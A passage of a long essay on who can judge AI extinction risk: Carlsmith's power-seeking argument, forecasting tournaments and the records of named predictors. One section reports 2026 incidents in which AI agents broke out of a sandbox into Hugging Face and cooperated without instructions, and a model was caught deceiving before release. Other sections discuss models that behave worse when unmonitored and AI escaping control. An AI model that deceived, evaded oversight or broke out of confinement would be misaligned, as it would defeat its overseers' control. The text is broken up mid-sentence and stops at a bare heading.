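Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, though, and explicit reasoning can apply to situations no one has experienced. The Apollo 11 engineers had never landed anybody on the Moon, but they had a theory of motion that had held up under nearly three centuries of testing. No one has a comparable theory of how goals form inside a neural network, so both camps have to argue from analogies and general ideas about how agents behave.

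### The case from practice

Sceptics who build things know how far a working demonstration is from a product, which is a better argument than their familiarity with neural networks. A driverless car from Stanford University won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005, but Waymo did not offer the general public rides with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Developers spent much of the time in between on rare situations that no one had thought to plan for.

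Real systems also fail in ordinary ways. They misread a form or stall when another company changes its software, and then somebody fixes them. Proponents imagine an AI that carries out a long, complicated plan against human opposition and gets nearly all of it right. That may be the least believable part of the story to someone who has spent years keeping software running, since complicated things hardly ever work the first time. And if AI spreads through the economy over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have many chances to find faults while the damage is still small. Much of this is knowledge by Kahneman and Klein's standard, because engineers have been through many deployments and usually found out within months which of their plans were too optimistic.

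But the sceptics' experience comes from systems that don't resist repair. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that it isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. The sceptics are also reassured by how slow deployment is, but an AI that was good at engineering might speed it up.

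Engineers also can't assume that a larger system will behave like the smaller ones they know. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses "emergence" to mean a qualitative change that results from an increase in scale alone. One of his examples is machine learning itself, which researchers had discussed since the 1950s but which became a dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. If such changes are common, a pattern can hold for years and then stop at a scale that nobody predicted.

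AI practitioners have predicted change both too early and too late. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still training and hiring them in large numbers in 2025. Hinton knew neural networks as well as anyone but had never worked as a radiologist, whose job involves much besides reading scans. Most AI researchers, meanwhile, had spent decades dismissing the neural networks that Hinton worked on, and the researchers in Grace's surveys moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Experience taught all these people how to build the systems of the day, but it seems to have taught them much less about how fast capability would grow or how fast others would put it to use.

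The people who build a technology may know its weaknesses better than anyone else does. MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, found in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who produce technical knowledge are often less certain of it than people one step away, who rely on it without seeing how it was produced. People who are further away, or who oppose the technology, are uncertain again, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. Confidence in a technology therefore does not simply rise with familiarity. On this account, an engineer's warning from inside an AI laboratory, or doubts about what current models can do, deserve more attention than an executive's assurance that the models are under control or promise that superintelligence is two years away.

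The people who build a technology don't always judge it best, however. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers, and the meteorologists who used their models, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. *Truth Machines* (2006), a blog post, quotes Lahsen's observation that users further from the models sometimes knew of limitations that the modellers were unwilling to acknowledge. One user complained that the developers had built a shell around themselves that no outside ideas could enter. People who work closely with a technology know more about it, but they also have a reason to defend it. LeCun and Ng have worked with deep learning for decades, and neither sounds uncertain about extinction. They fit MacKenzie's pattern only if one counts them as a step removed from today's leading models, which other people build in private.

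### How much the incidents of 2026 teach

For years, proponents who described agents evading their overseers had to rely mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, engineers and safety researchers have had a real case to study.

Field experience gives good feedback on some claims. The engineers who built the sandbox quickly learned where it leaked. Current agents proved able to cooperate without instructions and to get out of a test, so anyone who thought they couldn't was wrong. OpenAI also learned from the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra that it could catch at least some deception before release.

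It is much harder to learn from such cases whether people could correct a far more capable system. The fire commanders in Klein's research had learned to judge fires over more than a decade. Serious incidents with AI agents are still few, and developers replace the models between incidents, so a lesson from this year's agents may not apply to next year's. Developers also learn only from the agents they catch, so they would learn nothing from an agent that hid its behaviour successfully.

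A string of recoveries is also weak evidence because it cannot rule out a small risk of an incident beyond repair. Suppose people have recovered from twenty incidents in a row. If one incident in ten were beyond repair, the chance of such a run would be only 12 per cent, so the run would be evidence against a risk that high. If one in a thousand were beyond repair, the chance would be 98 per cent, so the run would be almost no evidence against a risk that low. Even this calculation assumes that later incidents will be like the earlier ones, which proponents deny.

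Feedback has to be clear as well as quick, and the break-in was unclear enough that LeCun and Hinton each took it as support for what they already thought. People learn more from an event if they have said beforehand what would change their minds. The sceptics of 2023 did this when they asked to see an AI that copies itself and avoids being shut down. The break-in comes closer to this than anything they had seen at the time, but escaping a poorly sealed test is much easier than surviving a determined attempt to switch everything off.

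### An argument that crosses several fields

Since nobody can practise on a superintelligence, proponents join together claims from several fields. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, did this with unusual care. He considered AI systems with three properties. They do better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith divided the argument that such systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The table sets beside each premise the people who probably know most about it:

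| Step | Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Machine learning researchers, chip engineers |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Economists, executives, military planners |
| Goals | It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Alignment researchers, machine learning researchers |
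| Failure in use | Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | Engineers who run deployed systems, security specialists |
| Failure of correction | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Security and military specialists and biologists, on how AI could gain power; political scientists and historians, on how society would respond |
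| Value | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophers |

The six numbers multiply to about 5 per cent, which was Carlsmith's overall estimate in April 2021. He called it highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

No single career covers all these rows, and complete knowledge of one row would often change the overall estimate only slightly. The evidence on capability has probably changed the most since 2021, but a machine learning researcher who became certain of the capability premise and agreed with Carlsmith's other numbers would raise the estimate only from 5 to 8 per cent.

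The total risk depends far more on the two premises to which Carlsmith gave 40 per cent, those about goals and correction. Somebody who gave each of these 20 per cent and accepted the other figures would get a total of 1.3 per cent, while somebody who gave each 80 per cent would get 21 per cent. Experience also helps least with these two premises, because they concern how very capable systems would behave and whether people could stop them.

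A specialist can do more to refute this argument than to establish it. If any one of the six premises is false, the product of their probabilities is zero, so in principle an expert in one field could defeat the argument alone. Mitchell's doubts about capability and LeCun's about control are both objections of this kind. A narrowly trained sceptic therefore has an advantage over a narrowly trained proponent, provided the sceptic's field does show that a premise is false.

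To reach Ng's estimate of one in 10 million while accepting Carlsmith's other four numbers, one would have to put the premises about goals and correction at roughly one in 1,800 each. The comparison is rough, since Ng's figure is for extinction over a century. Still, it is hard to think of any experience with present systems that could justify such odds on both. Refuting Carlsmith's argument would also not remove every danger, because he deals only with AI that seeks power because of faulty objectives. He leaves out, for example, people who deliberately use AI to do harm.

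Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation and has called the error behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost anything looks unlikely if you split it into enough stages. Ten stages at 80 per cent each multiply to about 11 per cent. The total will be too low if the estimator forgets that later stages become more likely when earlier ones are true, or that the event could happen another way. Because Carlsmith knew of this problem, he made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises and added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps.

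### Judging outside one's field

Because arguing about AI risk takes so many kinds of knowledge, people can easily end up speaking about things they don't understand. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) discusses experts who pass confident judgement outside their own field, such as Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, explaining the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is clearly a hybridized question too.

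By this standard, nearly everyone in the dispute is trespassing outside their own field. LeCun, Ng and Hinton have no special training in how governments respond to emergencies. Bostrom and Carlsmith are philosophers who predict how training will affect a neural network. Field's survey found similar gaps in expertise on both sides.

Trespassers can defend themselves in several ways, but Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. Some say that the other field has nothing to offer. A machine learning researcher who dismisses alignment theory as science fiction makes this defence, and so does a proponent who ignores what economists know about how slowly firms adopt new technology. Outsiders are badly placed to recognise a worthless field, though some fields are worthless (Ballantyne mentions astrology). Others say that evidence from their own field settles the matter, but they then have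 to explain why informed people still argue about it.

Probably the most common defence of reasoning across disciplines is that a good reasoner can reason well about anything. Research on learning gives this little support. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. In another, researchers told middle-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one explained that 36 was easy to get because it only took adding. A philosopher who treats a neural network as an ideally rational agent may be making a more defensible version of this mistake, and so may an engineer who treats a superintelligence as another piece of software to debug.

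Ballantyne concludes that trespassers should usually be less confident, which doesn't necessarily mean they should think the risk is lower. LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction at zero, would have to raise his estimate, and Yudkowsky would have to lower his.

In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters a great deal for AI risk, because philosophers are trespassing if the question belongs to machine learning, while most machine learning researchers are trespassing if it belongs to alignment research. People can also claim a question as their own without any proven ability to answer it. Nobody has a record of correct predictions about superintelligent machines, so there may be no experts on that part of the argument for trespassers to defer to.

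Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, although Smith reads him as telling people to stay within their own fields. Ballantyne suggests that people who trespass work with someone from the other field who can test their ideas. He also allows experts to make conditional claims. For example, an alignment researcher could work out what would follow if companies gave AI agents very little supervision, and leave economists to judge whether companies will do so.

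People can learn enough of another field to be useful there, but it takes a long time. After nearly a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, the sociologist Harry Collins answered technical questions well enough to pass as one of them, though the test excluded mathematics. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call what he acquired "interactional expertise", fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work.

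One of Collins's arguments with a physicist was, like much of the dispute about AI, about what happens when something is scaled up. In 2000 Barry Barish was directing LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the required level, so only the extra length was still needed. Collins, drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, asked whether the big detectors would run in a configuration not used in the prototype, which could bring new kinds of noise. Barish agreed that this could happen, but expected only "technical noise", which is hard to remove but doesn't threaten the principle. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, so Barish was right on the main point.

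The outsider asked a good question, but the practitioner judged the answer more accurately, which is some reason to trust builders about scale. However, Barish's team could switch on the large detectors, find the noise and try again. Proponents doubt that developers will have this chance with a superintelligence.

Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation can leave readers feeling that they understand a science when they don't. The warning applies to people who have learned about neural networks from essays on AI risk, and to engineers who have learned about AI risk from a podcast. Collins and Evans also suggest that people who lose touch with a field's practitioners begin to distort its language. A philosopher can avoid this by talking regularly to machine learning researchers. But nobody has experience of controlling superintelligent machines, so a mistaken way of speaking about it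 could last for a long time.

### Plausible stories without feedback

An argument can be consistent and still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein observe that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their information rather than its quality. They recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and writes down the reasons. It helps because people think of more objections when they treat the failure as certain. A company about to release a powerful model could use it to find dangers that its staff had been reluctant to mention. But people who have spent years imagining that AI has destroyed humanity will have thought of many ways it could happen, and thinking of many doesn't make any of them likely.

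Some people close to the effective altruism movement have been uneasy about this. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said he would want the arguments analysed much better before he felt comfortable urging people to switch from other good work to AI. Carlsmith lists Garfinkel among those who think the arguments for catastrophe have drifted over the years. If people replace their reasons but keep their conclusion, it may never have depended on those reasons. Carlsmith answers that the central idea, that powerful agents with faulty objectives might try to take power from people, has hardly changed.

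Sceptics also rely on untested scenarios. It is plausible that companies will notice trouble early and governments will then step in, but nobody has seen this happen with an AI cleverer than the people responsible for it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the way experts reason affects how often they are right. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As Kahneman and Klein summarise the results, these experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Some, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, used one big idea to explain everything. Those he called foxes drew on many smaller ideas, changed their minds more readily and made more accurate forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality, perhaps because they knew enough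 about it to explain away whatever didn't fit.

Both camps have hedgehogs. Yudkowsky argues from a small number of big ideas, but so does Andreessen, and "new technology always spreads slowly" is a big idea too. Wide reading doesn't make someone a fox, since a person can use facts from ten fields to defend a single theory. The foxes' advantage in forecasting was also modest, and simple statistical rules did better than they did. Those rules need many similar cases, and superintelligence has none. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is impossible because too much depends on accidents. If so, neither camp has grounds for confidence about how society would respond to an AI that was escaping control, and that response is a large part of Carlsmith's premise about correction.

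In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Steinhardt tries to work out how to combine practical experience with abstract argument. He describes an Engineering approach, which starts from the faults of existing systems and asks which could get worse, and a Philosophy approach, which starts from very advanced systems and relies on thought experiments. The division is a little like Field's between people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent. Both approaches lead to the view that faulty objectives are a growing problem, the first through cases such as Facebook's recommendation system and the second through arguments like those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They differ on what to worry about next. On the Philosophy approach, most failures of self-driving cars are temporary and more data will fix them. The serious problem is whether an AI will behave well in situations for which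 people cannot supply any data, even in principle.

Steinhardt, who came from the engineering side, concluded that most machine learning researchers underrate thought experiments, that philosophically minded people underrate data, and that nobody has a single good approach. He argues for thought experiments from the field's history. Scaling has brought surprises before, so engineers should expect more of them, including failures that no existing system shows. He also thinks that well-chosen experiments on present systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

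If he is right about this, researchers can sometimes get feedback on a theoretical worry without waiting for a superintelligence. Someone who suspects that models will behave worse when their inputs suggest nobody is monitoring them can give a model such inputs, after stating which result would count against the suspicion. Designing such a test requires understanding both the theory and how the models work. The result will still come from a model that people can switch off, and the engineer and the philosopher will probably disagree about how far it applies to a model that people can't switch off.

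## Forecasting records of specialists and generalists

If a certain background gave people better judgement about AI, people with that background should have made better predictions than everyone else. For decades nobody could check this properly, because hardly anyone who wrote about the future of AI gave both a date and a clear test. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has put the same precise questions to specialists and superforecasters, and the answers to a few of them are now known.

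### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts', and both looked like older predictions that had already failed.

A forecast of 15 to 25 years is comfortable for the forecaster, because it is near enough to make the subject urgent and far enough away that few readers will check it. Some recent forecasts still fall within that range. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave 2047, which was 24 years ahead. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel gave 2050 for AGI, also 24 years ahead, assuming it arrives this century (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

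*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves it open whether researchers' predicted dates have moved closer because of evidence or because of the old habit. The match between the two surveys may be a coincidence, since they asked different people about different definitions. The habit also can't explain everything, because the researchers in Grace's 2016 survey predicted 2061, 45 years ahead.

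### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Most of the superforecasters had earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a world politics forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence agency.

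Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's forecasts and reasons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes incentives both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An accuracy prize alone would give no incentive on a question about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect it if extinction occurred.

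The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The medians for that were 12 per cent for the specialists and 2.13 per cent for the superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

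Months of debate barely changed these numbers. Karger and colleagues point out that ideally rational people who shared their arguments should have moved closer to agreement. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their own side, which is easier to do when no result will soon show who was wrong.

### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the results concerned how well AI would do on a hard test, and both groups had underestimated it on all four. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

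| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups scored badly on the Olympiad question, and the specialists did only slightly better than the superforecasters. A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred. Lower scores are better. The event did occur, so the specialists' 8.6 per cent scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent scores about 0.95. Someone who knew nothing about AI and answered 50 per cent would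 have scored 0.25.

The difference looks larger as a likelihood ratio. The specialists thought the gold medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did (8.6% divided by 2.3%), so anyone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the specialists by 3.7 to 1. The other three results also favour the specialists, each by a ratio of between 2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but only independent results can be combined this way. These results all depended on how fast language models improved in the same few years, so the true figure is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65.

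The specialists' advantage disappears across the full set of settled questions, on which experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, which helps to explain the result. In 2024 a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

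In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood something about neural networks that the superforecasters missed. Or people may tend to be enthusiastic about the technology they study, and the AI specialists happened to study the one that boomed. Four related results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

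Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not beat the trend rule. The public's poor score suggests that expertise or forecasting skill improves accuracy, but the tournament gives no reason to rank one above the other in general.

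### Two groups of eleven

Nobody changed their mind during the tournament. In July 2023 one of its critics, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that this was because many participants had never met the argument for extinction before and had to absorb it while busy with a dozen other questions. The institute had already held an eight-week debate about AI alone, which left the eleven concerned participants at a median of 20 per cent and the eleven sceptics at 0.12 per cent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) analyses what kept the two groups apart.

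The concerned participants and the two sceptics who were not superforecasters were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism. The institute picked participants because they disagreed, so the study can't show how many experts are worried or how many superforecasters are not. It is more useful for finding out what such people disagree about.

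Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The institute defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 90 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88. But the groups expected very different consequences. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

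The two groups reached these answers from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare no better against something much cleverer than themselves. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither comes from machine learning.

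The definition of catastrophe also made the groups look further apart than they were. It covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under a trillion dollars a year. When the institute asked about more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1 per cent and the concerned group's to 32 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Several sceptics said that even 1 per cent was a high risk, and many regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

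The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the testers found this, the sceptics would worry more, and if they didn't, the concerned participants would worry less. But for a typical pair with one member from each group, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

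Arithmetic accounts for part of this. People's present estimates should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent gives some event a 20 per cent chance of happening. The sceptic's estimate will rise to 3.37 per cent if the event happens and fall to 0.41 per cent if it doesn't, which gives a weighted average of 1 per cent. The sceptic couldn't consistently plan to go above 5 per cent if the event happens, because a 20 per cent chance of holding a higher estimate would be enough to push the average above 1 per cent.

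Only an event that seems very unlikely today could greatly raise the estimate of a sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent. For example, the sceptic must now give any event that would raise the estimate to 10 per cent at most a 1.2 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes the related point that if a single likely answer could bring the groups together, they would already disagree less.

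Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That makes sense if the peers are well informed and would only change their minds for a good reason. It also means that each group's view of the risk depends partly on what its own members think.

Participants' estimates changed only slightly, and little of that change came from debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

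### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a larger and more varied group that answers a new set of questions roughly every month and will return to old ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions, and everyone could earn more by being accurate.

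People with ties to effective altruism made up 28 per cent of the experts who replied but only 14 per cent of those invited. Giving their answers less weight hardly changed the results, which suggests that their overrepresentation caused little bias. Reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between the experts who replied and those who didn't.

The experts' professions made almost no difference to their forecasts of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on every forecast that had a clear direction, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups were small enough that the comparisons could have missed modest differences, but there was no sign that economists were more sceptical or company engineers more optimistic. If computer scientists and economists make the same forecasts,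 neither profession can be much more accurate than the other.

Individual experts disagreed a great deal. When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them said at least 81 per cent and another quarter said 30 per cent or less. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) found that the four professions gave similar answers as groups, so the experts' fields do not explain their disagreement.

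The larger differences are between experts, superforecasters and the public:

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by the end of 2030 (asked in 2025) | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Year in which AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours (asked in 2026) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (asked in 2026) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

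In 2025 the superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress than the experts when the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026 the gap had mostly closed, and on some questions the superforecasters expected more progress than the experts. The institute had asked twice, about nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 stands for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

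The superforecasters started with lower forecasts, so they had further to revise them upward. Still, one would hope that people picked for their accuracy are ready to change their minds. That readiness also makes it risky to quote their 2022 forecasts as their current views.

The panel has so far been too cautious about what AI could do. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader objected that the jump was smaller than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems and earlier models had between them already solved three of that kind. This is a fair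 point about how much AI had improved, but the forecast was still too low.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated progress on METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. The figure was an hour and a half when the institute opened its survey in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. By December 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts had forecast that the measure would reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2028. "Often" is a looser standard than 80 per cent, but both dates now look late.

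### Predictions by named people

To avoid judging either camp by its worst prediction, the table below includes only public predictions about what AI can do, made by people who had taken a side on AI catastrophe. By December 2026, the deadline also had to have passed or events had to have plainly begun to show whether the prediction was right. One entry comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist who doubts that AI will end the world.

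| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| Christiano, 2021 | An 8% chance of the same | As above |
| Caplan, January 2023 | No AI will get an A on five of six of his economics exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on one of them two months later |
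| Musk, December 2024 | It is "increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025 | It did not |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Correct |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong for the software industry as a whole, closer to the truth inside leading AI companies |

Yudkowsky has the best claim to foresight here. He has no formal training in machine learning, yet he gave the gold medal nearly twice the probability that the tournament's AI specialists did, and seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. But he too thought it could easily fail to happen, and this is only one forecasting question. Christiano, who is also worried about catastrophe and has far more practical experience with language models, gave about the same probability as the specialists.

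Marcus was right about 2025 and Musk was wrong, but anyone could have correctly predicted "no AGI this year" in every year since the 1950s. This prediction resembles the no-change rule that beat most people in the tournament. Like that rule, it fails only when the change comes, which is when a correct forecast matters most.

Several better-known predictions are still open. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI that was "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In the same month Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029. The panel's experts were much more cautious, and on average expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, meaning AI that outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*,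 the Forecasting Research Institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected its report after readers pointed out the difference.

Judging people by their forecasting records favours those who name dates. LeCun's claim that no superhuman system could suddenly appear has no deadline, and neither does Hinton's fear that a benevolent superintelligence would take control away from people. Such claims may be wiser than Musk's dated predictions, but nobody can build a track record from them.

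### From progress to catastrophe

Specialists were somewhat better than superforecasters at predicting AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and they were also more worried. To see whether better forecasters were generally more worried, the institute compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their views on long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. Those questions covered nuclear weapons and hydrogen prices as well as AI, so they tested general forecasting skill more than knowledge of machine learning.

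Errors about the pace of progress do affect estimates of the risk. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). By these figures, someone who had expected slow progress and now sees rapid progress should raise their estimate about fivefold. But the sceptics and the concerned participants of 2023 agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and their estimates of the risk still differed more than a hundredfold. They could not have learned from benchmark scores how such an AI would behave or whether people could stop it.

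One reader of the 2023 results thought the superforecasters' scepticism should count heavily. The reader wrote that if an argument does not persuade intelligent people chosen for their record of good predictions, it is probably not good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. The reader also thought the concerned participants had more to lose by changing their minds, because their work would matter less.

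Superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3 per cent chance, which weakens this argument. Their habit of expecting slow change serves them well on most questions about world politics, but it failed on AI. Good forecasters also disagree among themselves. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting contests, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. Some of its members work on AI risk, so selection may have affected its estimate, as it may have affected the concerned group's.

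Few of the questions have been settled, and the tournament's next large batch is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the AI specialists gave a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. Small details can decide such questions. The panel's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

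Nobody has won or lost a prediction about extinction yet, but Caplan and Yudkowsky have a bet on it. In 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. A win for Caplan would be little evidence of who understands AI better. Suppose that in early 2023 a proponent gave catastrophe a 20 per cent chance by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and a sceptic put the chance at 0.12 per cent. The proponent would have given humanity about a 99 per cent chance of surviving until December 2026, and the sceptic almost exactly 100. Survival until then would therefore favour the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. The ratio would be even closer to 1 if the proponent expected most of the danger to come after 2030.

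## Employees, employers and incentives

Most forecasters have to judge AI by what AI companies choose to publish. Employees of those companies work with models that nobody outside has used, and many own shares whose value depends on what other people believe about those models. They may know more about the danger than anyone else but also have more reason to misdescribe it.

### Knowing more and having more at stake

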